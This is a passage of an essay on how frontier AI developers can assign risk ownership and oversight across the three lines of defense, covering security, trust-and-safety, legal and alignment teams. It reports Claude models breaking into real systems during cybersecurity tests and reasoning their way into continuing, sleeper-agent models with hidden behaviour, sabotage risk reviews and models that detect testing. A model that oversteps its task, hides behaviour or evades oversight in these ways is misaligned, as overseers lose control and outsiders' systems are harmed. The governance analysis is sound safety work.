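Even if Schuett is right, AI developers can take only limited comfort from the reply. Banks have large risk departments, yet they told Risk.net that the model needed near-constant revision. One senior risk manager at a large US bank estimated that the model was about 80% of the way to maturity, up from 30% three or four years earlier. A company starting with few risk staff should expect its first attempt to have serious flaws.

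### When one team's tasks fall in two lines

Once a company has sorted its tasks, it can regroup them by team. Some teams will have tasks in two lines, which is acceptable as long as nobody counts a team's judgment of its own work as challenge or assurance. The company then has three ways to arrange the work.

The company can split the team, so that some members build and others judge, under different executives. The judges begin with a good understanding of the work and gain distance from the builders. But the company needs enough experts for both groups, and each will be smaller. Work also slows when people who used to share a desk have to make formal requests to each other. And the judges' knowledge goes out of date unless they keep in touch with the builders. At the investment bank Zhivitskaya observed, some risk managers worked on the trading floor, and the central risk staff were supposed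 to spend time there every week, but most interviewees said this did not always happen. Distance also takes time to develop, since people who moved last month may hesitate to criticize their old colleagues.

Alternatively, the company can leave the builders where they are and give the judging to another team, such as risk management. This gives more independence from the start, because the new judges did not build anything they will review. The main drawback is that they may lack expertise. A team that cannot follow the work cannot properly check the builders' answers, like the staff who accepted Kerviel's, and it may take many months to learn. Many AI developers also have no suitable team. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, none of the 12 companies had a central function coordinating all AI risk management, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

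The third choice is to keep the team whole and have internal audit or another organization check its work. This keeps scarce experts together and disrupts daily work the least, but independence then depends entirely on the outside check. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior management can capture internal audit and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot ineffective practices. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit for AI risk, so most of them would have to build the function first or use another organization.

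Outside reviewers can find important problems. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to show that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports "important gaps and shortcomings" in it. The reviewers attributed these to the state of the field and did not single out the company, so better-placed insiders might have left the same gaps. Still, a board that read the review as well as the company's argument would have been better informed than one that read only the argument.

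However, outsiders usually work on the company's terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who pays them and what becomes public. Some evaluators have had limited access to models and very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. This should improve access, but there are already disagreements over publishing the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends further protections, including a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, limits on the auditor's other work for the company, and disclosure of financial ties.

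A July 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk starting in 2028. An annual audit will not be enough for a company that launches several models a year, because someone needs to challenge each launch decision separately.

The best choice depends mainly on how many experts the company has and how much harm a wrong judgment could do. If it has only a few experts, keeping the team whole and paying for a demanding outside check seems most practical. As the company grows, the case for splitting the team gets stronger, particularly where a mistake could kill many people. Giving the work to another team makes sense when that team already has most of the necessary skills.

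### An example: a filter against biological misuse

Suppose six engineers build a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. They also test it and tell executives whether it is good enough. Before a launch, they write 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter blocks 980. The result is useful, but the engineers probably tested the same tricks they had in mind when they built the filter, and a real attacker may think of others.

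The team's work, and the work around it, sorts as follows:

| Task | What decides its place | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Build the filter | It changes the product | First |
| Test it during development | The engineers are judging their own work | First |
| Set how strict it is and accept the remaining risk | It decides whether a risk is accepted | First |
| Advise on how to attack the filter in tests | It is expert advice, with no power to decide | Second |
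| Judge whether the tests support a launch | It judges others' work, under a separate executive | Second |
| Tell the board whether all of this worked | It is assurance from people independent of management | Third |

The head of product decides how strict the filter should be, because a stricter filter stops more attackers but also blocks more biology students with innocent questions. The engineers can recommend a setting, but the head of product is accountable for the result.

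The engineers should not make the judgment about the launch. Only two of them know enough biology to make it, and nobody on the chief risk officer's staff does. Moving one of the two specialists to that staff would not help with this launch, because that person would be reviewing a filter they had helped to build. The existing risk staff could give an independent opinion, but it would be of little value.

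For this launch, the company keeps the team together and hires an outside red team. The chief risk officer chooses and pays the testers, who write their own requests and see the records of every earlier test, including the 20 failures. They report to the chief risk officer, who challenges the head of product if the filter looks too weak. After the launch, one of the specialists moves permanently to the chief risk officer's staff to judge the next filter, which the others will build.

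The outside test will not stay valid for long. Gomez and colleagues rate tests like this, which examine how reliably a model and its filters behave, as the most expensive and the fastest to go out of date, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. The chief risk officer therefore needs money for repeat tests, from a budget the head of product does not control.

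## Placing research, product, security, trust-and-safety, policy and legal teams

Research and product teams are the easiest to place. They build the model and decide what people can do with it, so they own the risk and belong in the first line. Security, trust-and-safety, policy and legal teams each do several kinds of work, so the table sorts their work by task.

| Team | First-line tasks | Second-line tasks |
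|---|---|---|
| Research | Choose what to train; decide who inside the company may use a model | Usually none |
| Product | Choose features and customers; decide how strict the safeguards are | Usually none |
| Security | Guard the weights; control access; respond to intruders | Draft security standards; test whether other teams meet them |
| Trust and safety | Run filters; review flagged activity; ban accounts | Draft usage rules; track abuse across products |
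| Policy | Usually none | Draft usage rules or safety commitments; warn of coming legal duties |
| Legal | Decide whether a launch is lawful or an incident reportable | Write opinions; review compliance |

Lobbying is missing from the table because it belongs to no line.

### From project lead to executive

Schuett describes a chain of first-line responsibility in which managers of wider areas, such as reinforcement learning or gaming, sit between the project or product leads and the executive.

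The chain does little unless the company writes down which risks each manager may accept and which they must pass upward. Suppose a project lead trains a model on thousands of known software flaws to make it better at fixing code. The lead can accept the risk that early versions write bad code, since only the project's own staff use them. If tests show that the model has also learned to attack software, the decision should go to the head of the research area, who can assign more people to safeguards or restrict who uses the model. If the safeguards still look weak close to the release date, only the executive has the authority to hold back a model that customers expect.

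After passing a decision upward, the project lead must keep reporting new results because the lead sees them first. Schuett also expects the first line to inform the board about its risks, in addition to the chief risk officer's reports to the risk committee. Directors can then compare the two accounts of a model and ask about any differences.

Schuett warns against splitting ultimate responsibility. Suppose the head of research is responsible for how a model behaves, and the head of product for how people use it. Research trains the model to refuse requests for malware but tolerates some failures because product will run a filter. Product makes the filter lenient because a strict one annoys programmers and the model refuses most bad requests anyway. Each decision is reasonable given the other safeguard, but nobody has decided whether the two are enough together. If an attack succeeds, both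 executives can truthfully tell the board that they did what they agreed to do.

An argument for having two owners is that a single executive may not understand both training and customers. The Code of Practice also assigns ownership to suitable "members" of management, but it doesn't require two owners for the same risk from the same model. A company can follow that wording by giving different models to different executives.

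A better arrangement is for one executive to own each model at any given time, with a written handover when it moves from research to product. The handover document should list known risks and unfinished safeguards. If the head of product thinks the model isn't ready, they can then refuse to take it, and the head of research continues to own it.

Some researchers could reasonably be overseers instead, because they are best able to find fault with a model. But when a senior researcher reviews a colleague's project and both answer to the head of research, the review is still the department's own quality control. If project leads describe risk as something the safety team handles, they own it only formally, and the company should worry about its placement of research.

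Product managers choose who gets access to the model, which tools it can use and how strict the filter is. Those choices can matter as much as the model's abilities, so product managers are responsible for some of the risk even if they did not create those abilities and often cannot remove them. It is a bad sign if a product manager waits for the risk staff to decide whether a launch can go ahead, because the risk staff can't also challenge a decision they are making themselves.

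### Models with no product, or with several

A model can cause harm before it becomes part of a product. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic then temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing. Anthropic also set new requirements for outside organizations that run high-risk tests. Someone must have the authority to order such a pause when a model has no product manager.

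The head of research is the natural owner at this stage because they decide what to train and who may work with the result. The Code's definition of a model supports this, since it includes a company's most advanced versions, even those with few or no safeguards, which are usually the ones researchers use.

Internal use of a model also needs an owner. The Code's glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by its developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers internal deployment more narrowly, "in some cases" and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Under the framework, a model may be approved for continued development and internal use if its remaining risk is acceptable. Whoever approves the model accepts that risk, so the approval is a first-line decision.

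If only researchers use the model, the head of research should make that decision. If engineers across the company rely on it as a coding agent with access to the company's own software, it is effectively a product, and the executive who runs the internal engineering tools may be better placed to decide. The IIA counts support functions as first line, so this executive can be first line without serving customers.

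Either way, the owner benefits from the faster work the model allows, and no launch date forces anyone to review the risk. The company should therefore set its own deadline for that review, for example before the model first gets access to systems outside the research group. The risk has no owner if staff have used a model for weeks and nobody can say who approved it.

Several products may also share one model. Schuett uses the example of WaveNet, a Google speech model that is part of Google Assistant, and assigns the lowest level of responsibility to its research lead. That suits a model with one narrow use, but a frontier model may run in a chat application, a coding agent and an interface for other companies' software, and each adds its own risks. For example, the coding agent can run programs, and the interface lets a customer send millions of requests.

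One executive should own the risks that the products share and set minimum safeguards for all of them. Each product manager should own the risks that their product adds, and can strengthen the minimum safeguards but not weaken them. If one product's safeguards fall below the minimum, an attacker blocked by the chat application can switch to the API.

Product managers also have to tell the model's owner before they change how the model is used. The Code gives a material change in a model's use, or in the systems that contain it, as one example of a reason to update the report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable. A product manager who connects the model to customers' email without telling the owner could leave that report out of date.

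### Security teams

In its framework, OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights by encrypting them, monitoring them continuously and limiting access, for instance by requiring approval from more than one person. It also checks its controls through vulnerability scans, penetration tests (attempts to break in) and outside audits. It calls these checks "security assurance", but tests by a company's own security staff are not assurance in the three lines sense, because those staff work for management.

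The engineers who encrypt the model's weights and manage access to them are in the first line because they operate a control. The head of research, rather than the engineers, owns the risk of theft, because the head of research creates it by training the model and deciding how many people need its weights. The head of research remains accountable for that risk even if the engineers work for another executive.

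Staff who write security standards, or test whether research and product teams meet them, do second-line work. Marks points out that these staff may recommend standards, but management, and often the board, has to approve them. Exceptions should work the same way. If a research group wants to copy weights to a less secure cluster for a month, second-line staff can object, but a named owner has to accept the risk.

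Other industries have argued about this division for years, usually by asking whom the chief information security officer (CISO) should report to. In 2014, the US regulator of national banks issued standards for certain large banks that distinguished the duties of the three lines. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2021), banks then made their CISOs independent of the chief information officer, who runs the bank's technology. The CISOs' new bosses included chief risk officers, finance chiefs, chief executives and chief audit executives. Reporting to the chief audit executive is awkward because internal audit needs to be independent.

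The change was far from complete. In a late-2017 survey of 102 security chiefs across the US financial sector, 39% reported to the chief information officer, 14% to the chief risk officer and 8% to the chief executive, according to American Banker's *Bank cybersecurity heads seen in need of more CEO face time*.

Rules for financial firms require some independence for security and technology risk functions but don't specify which line they belong to. US examiners' guidance, summarized in JD Supra's *FFIEC Offers Guidance on Information Security Exams*, calls for a security officer who is independent of the staff running the technology and reports directly to the board or senior management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, requires all but the smallest financial firms to assign technology risk to a sufficiently independent control function. That function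 is responsible for both "managing and overseeing" the risk, duties that the three lines model normally assigns to different lines.

A 2025 survey of 39 major banks found that the second line tackles cyber risk in more than 90% of them (Risk.net, *In more than 90% of banks, second line tackles cyber risk*). A bank can still place its security chief in the first line and have a separate cyber-risk team in the second line check the chief's work.

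Outside banking, security chiefs more often report to technology leaders. Durgin's *CISOs Increasingly Positioned as Executive Leaders* reports that the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search collected data from 662 security chiefs between April and November 2025. Of these, 64% reported to a technology leader and 36% to someone else, such as the chief executive or general counsel, according to TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*. Among those with executive positions at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 44% reported to someone outside technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*.

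The usual argument for moving the security chief is that people find it hard to challenge their own manager. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* gives the example of a chief information officer who wants to collect terabytes of data quickly. If the security chief reports to that officer, the officer controls which rules the security chief can apply. A head of research who wants to start a new training run on Monday would have the same control over a security chief who reported to them.

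On the other hand, a security chief who works close to the engineers understands the systems better and can get changes made. Fortune (2024) reports one expert's view that the chief technology officer is the second-best boss for a security chief, after the chief executive. The expert thinks reporting to the chief information officer creates "unhealthy tension", because that officer may run only the office technology while security covers everything. A survey cited by Fortune found that about 16% of 50 cybersecurity executives reported to a chief technology officer and a quarter to a chief information officer.

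At a frontier developer, though, the chief technology officer may well own the risk from its products. The advice in Fortune therefore suits the engineers who run the controls better than the people who test those controls.

EY's *CISO Governance* describes a compromise that some financial institutions call the "1.5" line. The security chief reports to the chief information officer for daily operations and to the chief risk officer for oversight. EY warns that this can make accountability unclear and may still leave the security chief without full authority to make decisions. Much would depend on which of the two bosses sets the security chief's pay and settles disagreements.

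Most AI developers seem better off leaving the security chief in the first line, with enough authority to run strong controls, and putting a few testers under the chief risk officer. In a small company, the chief risk officer can hire outside testers instead. A company should reconsider this arrangement if the engineer who built an access control also decides whether a tester's complaint about it is resolved.

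### Trust-and-safety teams

Trust-and-safety teams mostly operate controls. OpenAI's list of tools for monitoring models after launch includes classifiers (programs that sort content, for example into allowed and forbidden), automated detection, human review and investigations. The staff who run these tools and ban accounts based on what they find belong to the first line.

Trust-and-safety staff who enforce the company's rules belong in the first line, even though they turn users away and earn no revenue. Someone who bans a user for writing malware is carrying out a decision the company has already made rather than challenging one. A bank's loan manager also turns people away and is still first line.

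The team that writes usage rules is harder to place. Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. This is a good reason to place the rule writers near the people who investigate abuse, since an investigator who finds a new kind of fraud can propose a rule and help adjust the classifiers. However, rule writers who also run the classifiers may prefer rules that the classifiers can easily enforce.

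Drafting the rules can be second-line work if the drafters report to someone other than the executive who owns the model. That executive should still approve the rules, as a first-line decision, because approving them means accepting risk. For example, anyone who approves a rule that lets security researchers ask for working attack code accepts the risk that some of those researchers are criminals.

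The strongest reason to place the team in the second line is that it tracks abuse across products. A criminal group might write phishing emails in the chat application and build malware through the interface, so each product's investigators would see only part of the operation. Mims notes that second-line staff keep enough separation from the first line to identify patterns and emerging risks. Analysts who can see all the products can tell a head of product that the safeguards are failing, even if each product's own figures look good.

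Independent checks are especially important where monitoring is the main safeguard. OpenAI believes that measures like monitoring after launch may address harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election, better than model evaluations beforehand. If the monitoring misses a campaign, an earlier test is unlikely to have given warning. The chief risk officer could have someone run a harmless imitation of such a campaign, without telling the monitoring staff, to see whether they notice it.

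People outside the developer sometimes operate part of a control. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers that use activity data to detect misuse and keep that data in the customer's own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

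When a customer's security staff receive the alerts about misuse of a model, they are outside all three of the developer's lines. The executive who approved this arrangement still owns the risk that the customer ignores an alert, or that the person who reads it is the one misusing the model. An overseer should ask how the developer would find out if either happened.

If a company learns about missed abuse only from the staff who run its filters, it has no second line of defense for misuse, even if its org chart shows one.

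### Policy teams

"Policy" can mean the rules for a company's users or its dealings with governments, so a member of a "policy team" could be working on either. Anthropic, for example, updates its usage policy and has also proposed in a paper that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime.

A chart of who manages the risks of AI models doesn't need to include lobbyists or building staff. Lobbyists don't reduce a model's risk, decide whether to accept it or judge how others manage it. Read strictly, the IIA's definition of the first line is broad enough to include both groups, because it covers support functions such as human resources and building services.

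Lobbyists learn early what governments are planning, which helps the lab manage risk. A lobbyist who warns the head of research that a new law will require incident reports is providing second-line support. The mapping can list this task without listing the rest of the lobbyist's job.

Safety commitments are the hardest part of policy work because the same document can bind a company's engineers and support its case to lawmakers. Shortly before California's frontier AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a post about its compliance framework. In it, the company describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents, and argues for a federal transparency standard. Making both points together is fine, but someone responsible for both setting commitments and making the company's case to lawmakers may prefer commitments that sound good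 in a hearing to ones that would delay a launch.

Schuett would usually keep policy teams out of the second line. An exception seems reasonable for staff who only draft and explain the company's safety commitments, if they understand the technical work and don't report to the head of lobbying. Executives who own the risks should approve the commitments, since they will have to keep them. Lobbying staff should not be able to change the conclusions of a risk assessment before the board reads it.

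### Legal teams

Under Schuett's rule, lawyers are in the second line when they advise and in the first line when they decide. An outside law firm's opinion is also advice, so someone inside the company still has to make the decision. If a launch requires approval from the company's own lawyer, that lawyer is making a first-line decision.

The lawyer's decision covers only the legal risk. A model can comply with every law and still help someone attack a power grid, and a lawyer is rarely the right person to decide whether that risk is acceptable. IIA also includes ensuring compliance in first-line roles, so a product manager can't hand all responsibility for it to a lawyer by asking for a legal opinion.

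Incident reporting is one reason a company has to settle this in advance. Companies that follow the Code must normally send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, and 10 days for a death. If a legal opinion takes a week, the company may miss the two-day or five-day deadline.

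The executive who owns the risk is accountable for the response but may be reluctant to report an embarrassing failure, so it makes sense for a named lawyer to decide whether the law requires a report. That decision is first-line work. A compliance officer who took no part in it should review the cases the lawyer chose not to report.

OpenAI's framework gives its legal function more than an advisory role. The function oversees updates to the framework and decides which ones are needed to keep it adequate. OpenAI also describes continuing legal and compliance reviews to ensure that those who manage risk follow the framework. Deciding on updates looks like first-line work, while the reviews look like second-line work.

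The lawyers can do both tasks as long as they don't also judge whether the framework is good enough. OpenAI has committed to making that assessment at least once every 12 months, and if its lawyers carried it out, they would be reviewing their own decisions. Material updates go to a board committee for oversight, which gives directors a chance to question the lawyers' judgment.

Placing every lawyer in the second line creates a conflict, because an overseer needs to record the company's failures frankly and a lawyer who defends the company in court has a reason to keep such descriptions out of writing. Some people would put all lawyers there because they owe their duties to the company and not to the manager who asks for help, which does make them more independent than most staff. A larger company can reduce the conflict by separating compliance from the rest of the legal work. OpenAI's framework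 lists a chief compliance officer and a general counsel as separate positions, though it does not specify whether one reports to the other.

A company can check whether its lawyers are in the right line by reading the records of its last few launches. If "legal approved it" is the only reason given for accepting a risk to the public, the lawyers have been making decisions that belong to the head of product.

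## Why alignment teams are hard to place

An alignment team trains the model, which looks like first-line work, and tests it, which looks like second-line work. Security and trust-and-safety teams also have tasks in both lines, but a company can usually find someone else to check a filter or an access control. Alignment work is harder to divide because most people who know how to test a model for deception also train models not to deceive.

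### What alignment staff do

| Task | Example | Relation to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Design safety training | Reward a model for admitting that it can't finish a task | Changes it |
| Write the principles a model is trained on | Decide when the model should refuse an instruction | Changes it |
| Study failures | Deliberately train a model to deceive, then try to correct it | Depends on who uses the result |
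| Assess a finished model's behavior | Test whether the model lies to users about its mistakes | Judges it |
| Advise on release | Tell executives whether the assessment supports a launch | Judges it |

The first two tasks look like ownership. In one kind of safety training that Anthropic uses, staff make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Training a model on thousands of such tasks changes the product.

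Writing the principles for constitutional AI is part of training a model, although it can look like second-line work because overseers often draft policies. In this method, which Schuett lists among first-line mitigations, feedback from a model applying those principles replaces people's ratings. A change in the wording can therefore change how the product behaves.

Assessment and advice look like oversight. Anthropic held a new 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use a model called Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Reviewers in such a process do second-line work if they advise the person who decides. The institute adds that the most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored internal use, so advice before release can't be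 the final check.

Companies don't always separate the two kinds of task in their own documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes "systematic alignment assessments" in a column of planned mitigations. The company's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses an alignment assessment as one of the claims in its argument about sabotage by its models. An assessment can serve both purposes, but it lowers a risk only if someone acts on the result. A mapping should list the assessment and the response to it as separate tasks, with different people responsible for each.

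Studying failures can be first-line or second-line work. The study of a deceptive model is first-line work if the training group uses the model to improve its next round of training, and second-line work if reviewers use it to find out whether the company's tests would have caught it.

One team often does all of this. On its website, Anthropic lists both "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight" as work of its Alignment team.

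### Safety training that also sells

Some alignment methods make a model more capable or easier to sell. The best-known is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published an influential version in 2017 to teach models goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Without such training, a language model often continues a question as if it were part of a longer text, so the method did much to turn these models into products.

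The separation rule bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. Whether alignment research in general falls under that ban is debatable, but training on human feedback much more clearly does. An executive who runs that training for the company's main model is helping to develop the product, even if everyone on the team joined to work on safety.

Safety training can also make a product worse, or seem to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version had been trained on early forms of the impossible tasks described above. The other had not, and its training also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees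 found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with the company's more recent models.

Choosing between the versions was a first-line decision, because it meant accepting some risk in return for a better product. An independent overseer might have asked whether the tests were sensitive enough for a small decline to be reassuring. The overseer might have lost the argument, since the evidence at the time was weak and some of it suggested the extra training made the model lazy. But if the people who design the training and run the tests also help choose the version, it is nobody's job to raise the question.

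### Few people can judge the work

It takes a specialist to tell whether a low rate of deception comes from good training or from an easy test.

When Anthropic's researchers investigated its models' intrusions into real systems, they had to decide what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust a model's account of its own reasoning. Anthropic reports that they sometimes disagreed on such questions and on how to interpret the evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing whether models would misbehave given the chance as a significantly harder scientific problem.

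The shortage of experts makes Schuett's proposal harder to apply. Schuett puts the head of alignment in the first line but also lists knowing how to develop more truthful language models as expertise that the second line can supply. At most companies, the people with that knowledge work for the head of alignment. The company can move some of them to the second line, which weakens the team that builds safeguards, or hire from outside, where there are few candidates. People who learned the same methods may also share blind spots, so a reviewer who has the right skills and reports to someone else could still miss what the builders missed.

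### Three ways to place the team

An invented example helps to compare the options. An alignment team develops new training to stop a model from deceiving its users. On the team's own test of 1,000 questions, deceptive answers fall from 8% to 1%. On a second test of the same size, which other people hold and the team has never seen, they fall only from 8% to 5%.

After the training, the model gives 10 deceptive answers on one test and 50 on the other, a gap too large to be due to chance. The team may have unintentionally tuned its training to the first test, or the second test may contain kinds of questions that nobody on the team thought of. If users' questions resemble the second test, an executive who hears only about the 1% rate on the first test will underestimate the problem fivefold.

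The main argument for placing the whole alignment team in the first line is that the team builds mitigations, and whoever creates a risk should also be responsible for reducing it. A head of research who runs the alignment team can't claim that another department is responsible for preventing model deception. The team also gets early access to training runs and can influence a model while it is still easy to change. The drawback is that its members share a boss, deadlines and probably bonuses with people who want the model to launch.

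In the example, the 1% would count as the research department's own quality control. Someone outside research, such as the chief risk officer's staff, would have to hold the second test, and the head of research would have to explain the 5%. This is a good outcome, but it depends on whether those staff can write and defend a good test. If the alignment team objects that the second test is unfair and nobody on the risk staff can answer, people will probably stop discussing the 5%.

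Some people favor putting the whole alignment team in the second line. They point out that alignment staff aim for safety, not output, and are often the employees most willing to object to a launch. A separate executive could protect their budget and pay. Building something doesn't automatically disqualify them from the second line, either. A bank's credit-risk specialists help design the lending rules and still challenge the loans that branches want to make.

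That comparison holds only up to a point. The specialists challenge other people's use of the rules. If they also had to judge whether the rules were any good, they would be reviewing their own work. An alignment team is in that position when it assesses a model it helped train. Caring about safety doesn't remove the problem, because someone who has spent a year on a method for preventing deception, and believes that lives may depend on it, has a strong reason to want it to work.

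The example turns out worst under this arrangement. Executives receive the 1% figure as an overseer's verdict, so the head of research has little reason to question it. Nobody has a duty to run the second test, because the company believes it already has oversight. The company could fix this by having another second-line group hold the test, but that would split the work after all.

**A split by task** keeps the staff who design training and write principles under the head of research, and puts those who assess models and advise on release under another executive. Staff who study failures go to whichever group uses most of their results. In the example, the assessors hold the second test and report the 5% to the head of research and the chief risk officer. The head of research must then either order more training or state in writing that they accept the remaining deception.

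The split also has drawbacks. It divides the experts into two smaller groups. The builders will also want to see the 50 deceptive answers so they can correct them, but once they have trained the model on those questions, a better score on the second test is weak evidence of improvement. The assessors can instead describe the kinds of failure they found and share a few examples, while keeping the remaining questions secret and writing new ones.

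The groups will also disagree about what counts as deception. Perhaps 15 of the 50 answers are lies told by a character in a story the user asked for, and the principles allow them. The builders shouldn't remove those answers from the total on their own authority. The assessors can report both figures, 5% and 3.5%, and explain why they think the principles are right or wrong.

As with other teams, the choice depends mainly on how many people the company has. A company with enough alignment researchers to staff both groups should split the team between the first and second lines. One with only four or five should keep them in the first line and pay outsiders to run the second test. Placing the whole team in the second line gives the company a weaker check than either alternative, though it is tempting because it seems to raise the status of safety work.

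### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Anthropic has come close to a split by giving one team, Alignment Stress-Testing, the job of finding fault with its other safety work. The team dates from January 2024, and its mandate is to attack the company's alignment methods and evaluations and show how they could fail. It also examines whether the company's safety commitments, and the tests that determine when they take effect, are good enough, but it doesn't run those tests.

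In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024), who leads the stress-testing team, calls it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run evaluations and build mitigations. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to seek internal feedback on its reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the stress-testing team took charge of that review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decisions.

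The review itself clearly belongs in the second line, since the team judges other people's work but does not make the decision. The team's independence depends on matters that Hubinger's talk does not cover, such as who sets its budget and whether it can go to the board without management's consent.

The team also does research using "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In a project called "sleeper agents", its members built models with hidden harmful behavior and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Hubinger gives two uses for such models. If a company argues that its AI is safe, reviewers can check whether they would have caught a model known to be unsafe by using the same argument. If nobody can make a convincing argument that the AI is safe, the models provide concrete evidence for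 pausing or taking other drastic action.

This research probably makes the team better at reviewing, because its members have seen safety training fail. It creates a conflict only if the company adopts a fix that the team designed and then asks the team whether the fix works. In that case, another reviewer should take over, just as an internal auditor would step aside from auditing an activity they used to run.

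### The 2025 sabotage risk report

The team's best-documented review is of a report that Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky published on October 28, 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company or its users in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the stress-testing team, and METR wrote an external one.

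The report mainly covers Claude Opus 4 and puts the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Both sets of reviewers agreed with that level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The authors accepted most of the criticism and published before settling the remaining disagreements. The outcome had few consequences because the model was below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a case. Anthropic (2025) describes the exercise as a pilot of a possible future accountability process.

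*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, describes the checking in more detail. The stress-testing team had all the information the authors had, checked their facts and redid much of the analysis. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. It received an unredacted copy of the report and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and could request information directly from many parts of the company. The outside reviewers still had to assume good faith on many points they couldn't verify.

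This is much better than self-review, since nobody who wrote the report also judged it. But the two endorsements count for somewhat less than two separate verdicts. METR had read a draft of the internal review, and the report changed over several rounds of work with both groups, so by the end the reviewers were partly judging a text they had helped to improve. That is normal for a second line, which supports as well as challenges, and it led to substantial changes in the report's threat models. For assurance, a board would also want to see the reviewers' objections to the first draft.

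Anthropic kept the arrangement for its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The stress-testing team wrote a review, and the company shared a draft of it with METR, along with the five passages left out of the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic also asks internal and external reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing passage by calling it sensitive.

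Outside reviewers again agreed in part but found weaknesses. In March 2026, METR (2026) disputed the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem. METR thought the results might be less informative because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. This doubt concerns the core of an alignment team's work, and a general risk department would have had trouble raising it.

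The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that on August 14, 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its earlier estimate of very low. The new estimate covers later models, so it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong in 2025.

### The assessments of the 2026 intrusions

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to judge its own models after a real failure. Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

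In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. On September 9, it published a longer assessment under its Alignment team's heading and withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing their task. It also said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

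In its September assessment, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It also admits its mistake over the training of Mythos 5. An outsider might never have learned about the two versions, so the case shows that people who judge their own work can find faults that others would miss.

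It also shows why a company needs outsiders. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic found the transcripts of that incident in August, before METR had reported anything, because it was gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

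The weakest part of the assessment, as oversight, is its evidence that more alignment training would have helped. Anthropic built 12 scenarios and scored how far each model bent its reasoning to justify what it was doing, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more alignment training averaged about 2.8. This is encouraging, and Anthropic had not used the scenarios in training. But Anthropic designed the training, wrote the scenarios and chose the scoring, so the result resembles the 1% in the invented example. Someone else's test could confirm it or produce a result like the 5%.

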